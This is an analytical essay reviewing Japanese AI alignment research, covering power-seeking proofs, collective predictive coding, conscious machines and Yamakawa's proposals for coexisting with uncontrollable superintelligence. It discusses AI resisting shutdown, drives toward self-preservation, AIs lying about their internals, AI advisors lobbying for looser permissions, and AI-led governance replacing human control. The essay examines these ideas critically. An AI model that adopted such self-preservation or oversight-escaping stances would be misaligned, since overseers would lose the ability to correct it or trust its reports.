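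This may be why Takahashi's broad definition of alignment covers whole societies as well as single models, for both present and future AI. He argues that AI does not work in isolation. For example, if every driver's navigation assistant recommends the same shortcut, the road jams even though each assistant did what its user asked.

For single models, his map of the field includes training on human feedback, tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and mathematical guarantees of safety. For societies, it includes governance, multi-agent systems, and mechanism design (devising rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result).

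ALIGN had a project at each level in 2024. Hayashi led the one on single models, which used singular learning theory to find out when a language model acquires new internal structure during training. The theory concerns how many settings of a network's parameters work almost as well as the best one. As ε gets smaller, the volume of settings whose error is within ε of the best shrinks roughly as ε to the power k. The exponent k, called the learning coefficient, measures the network's effective complexity, and a sudden change in it suggests that the network has learned a pattern in its data. Hayashi acknowledged in 2025 that exact calculations are hard even for toy models.

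The other project was about whether a mixture of humans, AI and superintelligence can reach a stable state. This depends partly on what a superintelligence would want, which Hayashi and Takahashi studied using the mathematics of ideal agents.

### AIXI and empowerment

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, build on a measure devised by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to gain reward in many different environments:

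Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. The sum covers every environment a computer could generate. Each extra bit in K(μ) halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the world, and chooses the action with the greatest value:

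Q*(h, a) = E[r + γV*(h′)]

In this formula, h is the history so far, a is the action and r is the next reward. V*(h′) is the value of acting optimally from the new history h′, and γ again makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probability. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many hypotheses and every possible sequence of actions.

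In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues devised Self-AIXI to avoid the exhaustive planning. It keeps a weighted collection of policies and uses them to predict its own behaviour. This prediction, written ζ, gives each action a probability. Self-AIXI then picks the action that would bring the most reward if it behaved as predicted afterwards. Hayashi and Takahashi have it maximize a slightly different quantity:

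Q^ζ(h, a) − λ ln[π*(a|h) / ζ(a|h)]

Q^ζ is the value of the action under ζ, the agent's prediction of itself, π* is the optimal policy, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm, averaged over the optimal policy's actions, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π* and ζ, which is zero when ζ matches π* and positive otherwise.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence its future. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and the resulting state. An agent that can reliably reach n distinct states has log₂ n bits of empowerment. For example, an agent choosing among four doors to four different rooms has 2 bits. It has none if all the doors lead to the same room or if someone has switched it off.

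Variational empowerment is an estimate of this quantity that uses the agent's own, imperfect model. Hayashi and Takahashi derive a simple relation between the two:

variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence between π* and ζ

If the agent in the hallway has 2 bits of empowerment and a divergence of 0.5 bits, the estimate is 1.5 bits. As the agent learns, the divergence falls to zero and the estimate rises to 2 bits. Universal AI "maximizes" variational empowerment in this sense.

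Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AI may seek power for two reasons. The first, which Alexander Turner and colleagues had already described, is that power is a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi add that an agent may also seek power because it values keeping its options open. If two regions offered the same immediate reward, such an agent would choose the one where it could do more. They warn that even an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity might behave this way.

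But although learning has improved its estimate, the agent in the hallway still has four doors. An agent with two doors would learn until its estimate reached 1 bit, and under the equation it would have no reason to look for a hallway with four. Hayashi and Takahashi explain why an agent would seek more options by observing that it often needs control to gain reward, which is also Turner's explanation.

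They describe the extra term as an established part of Self-AIXI but also note that setting λ to zero restores the original agent, so the term is their addition. When λ is positive, the formula favours actions that the agent overrates, which is the opposite of what they intend. They later treat λ as negative without comment. Calculating the term also requires the optimal policy, which the agent is trying to learn.

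Hayashi nevertheless concluded in his June 2025 talk that developers face a dilemma: they cannot reach AGI without making AI more autonomous, but more autonomous AI tends not to follow its users' instructions. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, written by the organizers of a meeting that July, states that he proved this mathematically.

The model contains no user who gives instructions, and an agent with more options need not misuse them, just as a taxi driver who knows more roads still takes passengers where they want to go. The worry is more convincing for shutdown, because an agent that values its 2 bits loses both when someone switches it off. Whether it would resist depends on how much it values them compared with the reward for complying. Hayashi and Takahashi suggest that designers could tune the weight so that reward eventually dominates.

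The proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI holds only in the limit of endless experience, and only if the agent's hypotheses include the real world. Hayashi and Takahashi also assume unlimited computing power and memory, and they ran no experiments. By contrast, designers of language models have limited computing power and usually give the models no bonus for keeping options open. The models may still learn to seek power because it helps with their tasks, but researchers have to test them to find out.

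### Can humans and AIs come to share beliefs?

If powerful AI may not obey, people need some other way to influence it. Hayashi looks for one in collective predictive coding, a theory that Tadahiro Taniguchi of Kyoto University proposed in 2023 to explain how a group comes to share symbols such as words. Ordinary predictive coding describes a single mind that adjusts its beliefs to predict what it will perceive. It does so by keeping a quantity called free energy low, which means predicting well without straying far from its prior beliefs. Taniguchi adds a term for the group:

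collective free energy = mismatch with shared symbols + Σ (each agent's departure from its prior beliefs + its prediction error)

Hayashi pointed out in *On the Collective Predictive Coding Hypothesis and the Phase Transition Phenomena* (2024) that the first term cannot be split into separate contributions from each agent. Making each AI behave well therefore does not determine how the group will behave, which is why Takahashi argues for studying whole societies. ALIGN also helped start this line of work. *Collective Predictive Coding as Model of Science* (2024) thanks Maruyama and ALIGN for making the researchers' collaboration possible.

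Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025), in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy*, treat shared symbols as a force acting on each agent's beliefs. The beliefs drift, with some random variation, towards whatever fits the agent's own observations, and the symbols also pull them towards the group's view. Under suitable assumptions, the beliefs settle into the distribution that Bayesian reasoning would give.

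Humans and AIs could in principle reach stable shared beliefs, but those beliefs could be false or cruel. In *A New Mathematical Theory of Communication* (2025), Hayashi calls the shared symbols a "double-edged sword" that could carry ethical norms or, if someone corrupted them, manipulate everyone who uses them. He lists symbols that change over time as an open problem, and real languages change constantly. He has also suggested, by analogy with singular learning theory, that the beliefs of a large community can change suddenly, as when scientists abandon an old theory. If so, a long period of agreement between humans and AIs would not guarantee that they would continue to agree.

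The best experimental evidence comes from a naming game. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, had 69 people each play with a computer agent. Both players attended to the same object, but each had only partial information about it, and one proposed a name for the other to accept or reject. In the theory, a listener who has put the object in category c and currently calls it s accepts a new name s* with probability

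min(1, P(c|s*) / P(c|s))

The listener always accepts a name that fits at least as well as the old one. If a name fits only half as well, the listener accepts it half the time. If both players follow this rule, their names come to reflect what they have jointly observed, although neither can see the other's internal state.

The pairs got better at sorting the objects, and people accepted names at close to the rates the formula predicts. The agent that used the formula came closer to the combined observations than an agent that learned only from its own. But in the version revised in October 2026, the researchers report no statistically significant difference between that agent and one that accepted every name. Accepting every name probably did little harm because nobody in the game had a reason to mislead their partner. The game is therefore a poor model of conflicts such as the one people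 and a superintelligence might have over who should control a power grid.

At the July 2025 meeting, Hayashi also described simulations in which language models with opposing opinions talked until their opinions neutralized each other. The resulting compromise can be inaccurate, for example if one model describes a drug as safe and the other describes it as lethal. He suggested that where people cannot physically shut AIs down, they might steer them by influencing the AIs' beliefs, as election campaigns do with voters. He called this "cognitive warfare against AI". AIs could influence people's beliefs in the same way, and may well be better at it than people are.

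Researchers from ALIGN, Kyoto University and several other institutions extended the theory in *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026). They add the collective term to a model of many agents that learn from reward, and describe a plural society as a stable distribution of beliefs with several peaks. This answers the worry that shared symbols would make everyone think alike. However, a society split into two hostile camps also has two peaks, and polarization is one of the problems they set out to solve. A plural society must therefore differ from a polarized one in how its groups treat one another. To foster trust, they propose social mechanisms called "gardeners", which they have yet to design.

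Others in Japan have begun to apply the theory to AIs alone. In the 2026 conference paper *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel*, Inoue looks for conditions under which superintelligences could communicate almost perfectly, and asks whether this might help ethical norms emerge. It might, but it would also make it easier for AIs to cooperate against people.

### Kanai and conscious machines

Kanai studied human vision before he worked on AI, completing a doctorate on the subject at Utrecht University in 2005. He then worked at the California Institute of Technology, University College London and the University of Sussex before joining Araya full-time in 2015, according to GESDA's *Ryota Kanai* (2025). He manages a Japanese government project on AI-assisted brain-machine interfaces, according to SCAI's *Ryota Kanai* (2023).

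Kanai's goal is to create artificial consciousness. In *Creating Artificial Consciousness*, an interview with Kanai, Bright lists the ingredients as deep neural networks, integrated information and intrinsic motivation. Integrated information measures how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. Intrinsic motivation means drives, such as curiosity, that do not depend on outside reward. Empowerment, which rewards an agent for keeping its options open, can serve as one of these drives. An agent that engineers deliberately reward in this way has a reason to seek power, so Hayashi and Takahashi's warning applies to it more directly than to language models.

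Kanai and colleagues have proposed that information generation, the ability to compress information and later unpack it in a form that suits the system's current purposes, is enough to make a system conscious. Wiese (2020), in *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, disagreed that it is enough, but thought it might be a necessary feature that many theories of consciousness share. Wiese's more cautious view seems right, since some fairly ordinary neural networks compress images and generate new ones from the result.

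Kanai and Fujisawa (2024), in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness*, argue that a theory of consciousness should be universal, meaning that it should determine whether any system that changes over time is conscious, given a full description of that system. The answer must also depend on the system itself and not on how an observer interprets it. A theory that requires information to enter a "workspace", for instance, would have to define a workspace as precisely for a computer as for a brain. This is a sensible requirement if people are ever to settle whether an AI is conscious, but it does not establish which existing machines are conscious.

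Kanai has said little about the danger of AGI itself, although he co-founded ALIGN and helped to host the 2023 conference. His remarks on conscious AI come closest. Mind Matters' *Neuroscientist* (2021) quotes him as saying that he thinks it is technically feasible but is unsure whether people should want it. He does see a possible benefit for safety. If nobody can work out why an AI behaves as it does, developers could give it metacognition, the ability to report on its own internal states, and ask it.

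An AI's reports on its own workings would be very useful if they were true. But people often misjudge the reasons for their own behaviour, and an AI with something to hide could lie, so engineers would still have to check its answers against what happens inside the network. This kind of metacognition may not require consciousness, since a program can report on its own workings without feeling anything.

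Other researchers argue in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025) that the threat to humanity comes from an AI's intelligence, not its consciousness. They allow that consciousness could indirectly reduce the risk by helping with alignment, or increase it if AI needs consciousness to reach certain abilities. Kanai's proposal relies on the first possibility. If the second is also true, making an AI conscious so that it can explain itself would make it more capable too.

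## Yamakawa's case for living with AI that humans cannot control

Yamakawa goes further than Takahashi, Hayashi or Kanai. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence, and since 2023 he has been working out how they might live with it afterwards. He first proposed that people step aside and let AI lead. In later versions of the proposal, he pays more attention to how people would survive.

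### Handing over to digital life

In *Life revolution scenario* (2023), Yamakawa and Matsuo start from the fear that technology is putting the power to destroy everyone into more and more hands. Whoever holds that power has to be clever enough to govern it and peaceful enough not to fight over it, and Yamakawa and Matsuo think humans are neither. Human brains improve slowly because children resemble their parents. Humans, like other living things, also multiply for as long as resources last, which leads to waste and then to fights over what remains.

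Yamakawa and Matsuo arrange these difficulties in a tree of 17 problems. They argue that digital life could solve the seven most concrete ones, and that this would in turn solve the rest. Digital beings could share designs freely and understand one another's messages reliably. They could also shut down when there is no work for them and run again later, whereas an animal has to stay alive because nothing can restart it. Yamakawa and Matsuo therefore want people to hand technological leadership to a society of AI agents, a change they call the "life revolution".

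Digital life would probably not be so restrained. A program can copy itself in seconds, so its numbers can grow exponentially, far faster than any animal's. Two copies that need the same computer are rivals however well they understand each other. Yamakawa and Matsuo hope a shared goal would prevent conflict, but they also expect advanced AI to drift away from the goals people give it and towards its own survival. A shared goal could drift in the same way.

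Their choice of goal is also a problem. They take the universal goal of life to be the "survival of information", partly because they see no better candidate. They conclude that life on Earth will have succeeded if information about it lasts. Most of us would call a planet with no people left a case of extinction, but a well-kept archive of genomes and books there would meet their standard for success.

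Yamakawa later withdrew the paper from the journal he had sent it to and rewrote the first half for a conference. The new version, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies* (Yamakawa, 2024), emphasizes human survival and argues that a properly designed digital society could support the human one. He expects superintelligence within a decade, but thinks AI would still need people for decades or centuries after that, until digital life can sustain itself physically.

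### Planning for the loss of control

Yamakawa (2024), in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, gave the problem a research field of its own. Post-Singularity Symbiosis is the study of how humans could survive and do well if they cannot control superintelligence. He begins with three premises:

- Superintelligence will probably arrive, because the technology is advancing and would be hard to stop.
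- A superintelligence that lasts will want to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on.
- People should keep as many of their present values as they can while they adapt. (This is more of an aim than a premise.)

The second premise comes from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described these common drives in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2014. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to make paper clips can both do more with extra computers, and neither can do anything once someone switches it off. Either could therefore become dangerous without being hostile to people.

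Yamakawa divides the field into three areas. In the first, researchers would analyse superintelligence, for example by estimating when it would stop needing humans. He mentions that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned from records of human games. (Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them, which suggests how quickly that kind of usefulness can run out.)

The second area is guiding superintelligence. One theme is making it robust against attack, perhaps by staging mock attacks or bluffing about kill switches that people do not have. Yamakawa warns that such methods could destroy trust. They also might not work, since he published the idea online, where a future AI can read it. The third area is changing human society, for instance by decentralizing it so that one failure of a superintelligence does not make all of it collapse.

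Yamakawa presents all this as insurance. His field might turn out to be unnecessary, because superintelligence could take more than a century, people could decide to stop its development, or someone could find a way to control it. This insurance is sensible as long as it doesn't make losing control of AI more likely.

Yamakawa also wants people to consider what AI is owed. *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto, 2024) added the well-being of AI to the field's aims. In a Japanese article the same year, Yamakawa proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence adjust to each other and respect each other's sovereignty. He gave brain-like AGI, his older project, a new role as an intermediary that could think nearly as fast as a superintelligence but in a human way.

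### Might advanced AI become benevolent?

None of this explains why a superintelligence would concern itself with people. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) offers the Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis, which holds that advanced AI may come to have benevolent values under certain conditions. Yamakawa adopts it partly because human efforts would be futile if such convergence were impossible.

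That is a fairly good reason to act, but it is not evidence that the hypothesis is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the hypothesis is correct, and that if it is, good preparation raises humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 30%. Preparation then adds one percentage point to the overall chance of survival, which is a great deal when everyone's life is at stake. But without benevolent AI, human efforts would be futile only if people could neither control superintelligence nor refrain from building it. Yamakawa thinks people are unlikely to do either, but he does not rule it out.

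He says little about the conditions. *Proposing Human Survival Strategy based on the NAIA Vision*, his longer account from February 2025, offers the best clues. He hopes that many AIs, interacting in a shared environment and revising their rules as they learn, would discover that cooperation keeps their world stable. At first, they would also need people for power, maintenance and new hardware. He expects this dependence to fade, and says that an AI without compassion could then threaten human survival. A footnote describes the hypothesis as "not proven".

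The usual reply to hopes of this kind is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis contradicts the idea that an AI will become kind simply by becoming more intelligent. It does not refute Yamakawa's claim, because he makes benevolence depend on the AI's surroundings. The thesis allows that some surroundings might produce kind AIs more often than cruel ones, though researchers still have to find out which.

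Instrumental convergence is a bigger problem for Yamakawa because he accepts it. An AI that cooperates with people because it needs them loses that reason once it stops needing them. AIs may well develop rules against attacking one another, since each can retaliate, but those rules need not cover people who can't. Humans have elaborate moral codes for dealing with one another and still keep billions of hens in cages. Yamakawa needs an experiment in which strong agents continue to spare weak ones that have nothing left to offer, even as sparing them requires giving up more.

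He has since made his own task harder by arguing, in *Three-Path Consilience for Dureon*, presented in June 2026, that instrumental convergence does not depend on goals. Hurricanes and living cells also draw in energy and keep themselves going, and structures that do this well tend to last. He coins the word "dureon" for a mechanism that persists in a changing environment. He thinks that once an AI has a stable boundary and identity, the effects of the pressure to persist can accumulate in it, and outside control reaches a structural limit.

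The comparison is a useful warning that an AI without an explicit wish to survive could still behave as if it had one. But the conclusion about control doesn't follow. A sheepdog maintains itself, has a clear boundary and remains the same dog from day to day, yet shepherds control sheepdogs quite well. People may fail to control superintelligence because it is smarter than they are, but that is an older argument that doesn't depend on physics.

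### An alliance with AI

Yamakawa proposes the Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement (NAIA) to keep people safe until AIs become benevolent. NAIA would be a human organization that AIs would trust more than any other. It would promote research on machine ethics and help prevent wars, which damage the infrastructure AI relies on. It would also adjust each AI's permissions in response to audits of its behavior, using what he calls a Dynamic Adaptive Risk Gate.

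Yamakawa is looking for a middle course on control. If restrictions are too tight, an AI with other goals has a reason to get around them, and if they are too loose, rogue AIs can spread. So he would make a few rules absolute, such as a ban on large-scale harm, and let the AIs' ethics develop more freely beyond those rules. This means he hasn't given up on ordinary alignment and monitoring.

Selected AIs would also serve as "special advisors" to the organization that audits AI, which is a problem because an AI that wanted looser permissions could advise the people who set them. An organization whose purpose is to keep AI's trust would find it awkward to refuse. Yamakawa describes the alliance as a concept that needs more research, prototypes and legal work before anyone could set it up.

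### The manifesto

On 13 June 2025, at the Interop Tokyo technology fair, Yamakawa released *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, a one-sentence statement in his own name, and asked people to sign it. In it, he says that symbiosis between "diverse intelligences", including humans and AIs, is humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future. These intelligences would protect each other's well-being and avert catastrophic risks.

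Nine people had signed in advance, including the mathematical neuroscientist Shunichi Amari, the American AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, Taniguchi, who works on collective predictive coding, and the science fiction writer Satoshi Hase. It is unclear how many have signed since. A month later, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, speakers at an event for people who were hesitating blamed the slow growth in support on fear of a sudden intelligence explosion, Western and Christian ideas of human supremacy, instinct, and AI companies that officially call their products tools.

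Unlike the other fears, the fear of a sudden intelligence explosion is an argument. If AI overtakes people within weeks, there may be no time to build a relationship with it, and a change of culture would not help.

Hitoshi Matsubara, another early signatory, said at the event that AI can be both a tool and a partner. He gave the example of shogi, where programs now beat every professional, and the champion Sota Fujii trains with them and is more popular than any player before him. But shogi programs have no goals outside the game, and fans still pay to watch people play. A superintelligence could have its own uses for land and electricity, and there is no guarantee that people would still pay for what humans do.

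### Four measures

At the same event Yamakawa set out four measures: emergent machine ethics, an AI immune system, a mutual benefit treaty and resilient human organizations.

Emergent machine ethics is the study of how AIs might develop moral rules through interaction. Yamakawa, Rzepka, Endo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Machine Ethics* that human supervisors cannot keep up with superintelligence, that fixed values go out of date, and that controlling individual AIs does not control how they will behave as a group. They would first teach AI human values, then have AIs and humans evaluate one another, and use game theory to find out when friendly ethics would last.

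The game theory concerns evolutionarily stable strategies. If u(A, B) is what an agent with strategy A gains when it meets one with strategy B, then A can resist invasion by a rare newcomer B when

u(A, A) > u(B, A)

Suppose an AI loses 1 unit by sparing humans, and other AIs take 5 units from any AI they catch harming humans. If they catch half the offenders, the expected penalty is 2.5 and sparing humans is stable. If they catch one in ten, the expected penalty is 0.5 and an AI gains by harming humans. The AIs that punish usually lose something too, so they need a reason to do it on people's behalf. The researchers have not yet derived such conditions for real AI systems, and they describe convergence on friendly ethics as a hope and "not inevitable".

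Yamakawa imagines the AI immune system as a worldwide, decentralized network that detects harmful AI activity, then isolates the AI responsible or shuts it down before other AIs react and spread the damage. *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* mentions shutting a system down within ten seconds when it uses abnormal amounts of computing power. Speakers also discussed digital certificates showing that nobody has tampered with an AI. These certificates help to trace the AI but don't show what it will do.

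When another speaker asked who would decide what counts as harmful, Yamakawa separated facts from values. He expects evidence to settle disputes about facts, and wants higher-level rules that let different values coexist. This doesn't resolve the hardest cases, because an AI that considers human farming a waste of good land may have all its facts right. The immune system is also a form of control, exercised by friendly AIs instead of people, so people would still need to make sure that those AIs are friendly.

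Under the mutual benefit treaty, humans and AIs would run these defences together around the world. Treaties between states last partly because each side can retaliate if the other breaks them, and people may have no such power over superintelligence. When someone in the audience asked what humans could offer AI, Yamakawa suggested the robustness and redundancy that living societies have built up over long periods. AI could learn from that, but might need to do so only once.

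Resilient human organizations are decentralized groups that AIs trust. They would help lead a transition from government by humans to a period of collaboration, and then to government led by AI.

### The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter

The chapter that ALIGN opened on 1 January 2026 now brings this work together. Besides Yamakawa, it has 13 council members, including a legal philosopher, a phenomenologist, several AI researchers and a writer who posts about AI risk under the name bioshok. At the launch, Yamakawa said the chapter would settle its mission later and was looking for collaborators, helpers and money.

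Its public record since then is thin. It relaunched its website and published a logo on 1 March. As of April 2026, Yamakawa's *Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* listed four public discussions, all from 2025. Research has gone somewhat better. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and Rzepka (2026) wrote the preface for a workshop on formal and emergent machine ethics, held in January at a major AI conference in Singapore. They wanted formal verification and emergent approaches to be used together, a more moderate position than treating control as hopeless.

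### Does symbiosis require alignment first?

When Yamakawa posted the manifesto online, one reader objected that people would have to solve the alignment or control problem before they could live as equals with superintelligence, because otherwise it would eventually do something catastrophic. Another reader replied that the manifesto doesn't rule out more work on alignment, and that it is useful for cases where control fails and the AI is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

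The reply is right that such cases deserve some thought. If an AI cares about people a little, their institutions and how they have treated it might make a difference. If it doesn't care at all, the four measures offer little, because each depends on powerful AIs already having some reason to help. But the reply understates the manifesto by treating symbiosis as a fallback for when control fails. Yamakawa asked people to sign a statement calling it the most promising route.

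Yamakawa may also be conceding too much. People still decide which AI systems to build, fund and run, and they would be giving up that power in return for a promise they could not enforce. A government that thinks control is bound to fail has less reason to pay for it or to negotiate a halt, so predicting failure could make it more likely. Yamakawa answers, rightly, that preparing for failure is prudent. But preparing for AI to govern is different, because people could not reverse that decision if the AI turned out to be untrustworthy.

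### Would natural selection keep people alive?

Symbiosis can become harmful to one partner. Hamada (2026), in *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想*, gives the example of fungi that supply plants with phosphorus. In soil already rich in phosphorus, the plants gain less and the fungi become more like parasites. Such partnerships stay stable when partners can detect cheating and punish it. Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, likewise describes coexistence as conditional and subject to governance.

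In November 2026, MIT researchers Lo and Zhao modeled how natural selection might affect such a partnership in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, some AI systems use part of their resources to help people, while others use everything to copy themselves. Systems of the same design can all fail together, for example when they share a flaw, and people then restore some of them, preferably the helpful ones. Helping therefore leaves a system with fewer resources for copying in normal times but improves its chance of being restored after a disaster.

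If people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

Here p is the chance of a disaster in each generation of AI, and c is the fraction of resources that helping uses up. People restore a helpful system with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, and r is the difference between these probabilities. h_A/h_H is the ratio of AI's ability to restore itself to people's ability to restore it. If the formula gives a negative number, the share is zero.

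With a 2% chance of disaster and a cost of 5%, selection favours 40% helpful behaviour if people never restore a selfish system and AI cannot restore itself. If s is 90%, the figure falls to about 28%. It drops to about 3% once AI can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can, and to zero a little beyond that.

Even 40% might not be enough. If selfish behaviour harms people as much as helpful behaviour benefits them, the overall effect is harmful, and the harm grows as AI becomes more abundant. In the model, an AI population that can restore itself may eventually eliminate humans, while one that cannot weakens as people decline and so does not wipe them out. Selection alone is therefore a poor guarantee of human survival, especially once AI stops needing people, which is the stage Yamakawa worries about.

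Rewards in normal times work much better. With s at 90%, a bonus worth just over 6% of a system's normal output would make fully helpful behaviour the winning strategy. A mutual benefit treaty could set up such rewards, as long as people still had something AI could use and could tell real help from fake help. But checking takes effort, and everyone would prefer to leave it to someone else.

Lo and Zhao partly agree with Yamakawa about control. If evaluators make mistakes, very harsh penalties can favour AIs that evade them, and good behaviour that depends on restrictions tends to fade once the restrictions end. But in their model people are safest while AI depends on them, which is a reason to prolong that dependence rather than plan a handover.

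The model assumes that AIs compete and that kindness puts them at a disadvantage. A single superintelligence would have no rivals, so it might stay benevolent if it began that way, but the outcome would depend entirely on how it began. At the first dialogue, participants preferred a world of many AIs with different values, which they compared to the eight million gods of Shinto. Having many AIs would protect people from a single bad ruler but expose benevolent AIs to competition from less scrupulous ones.
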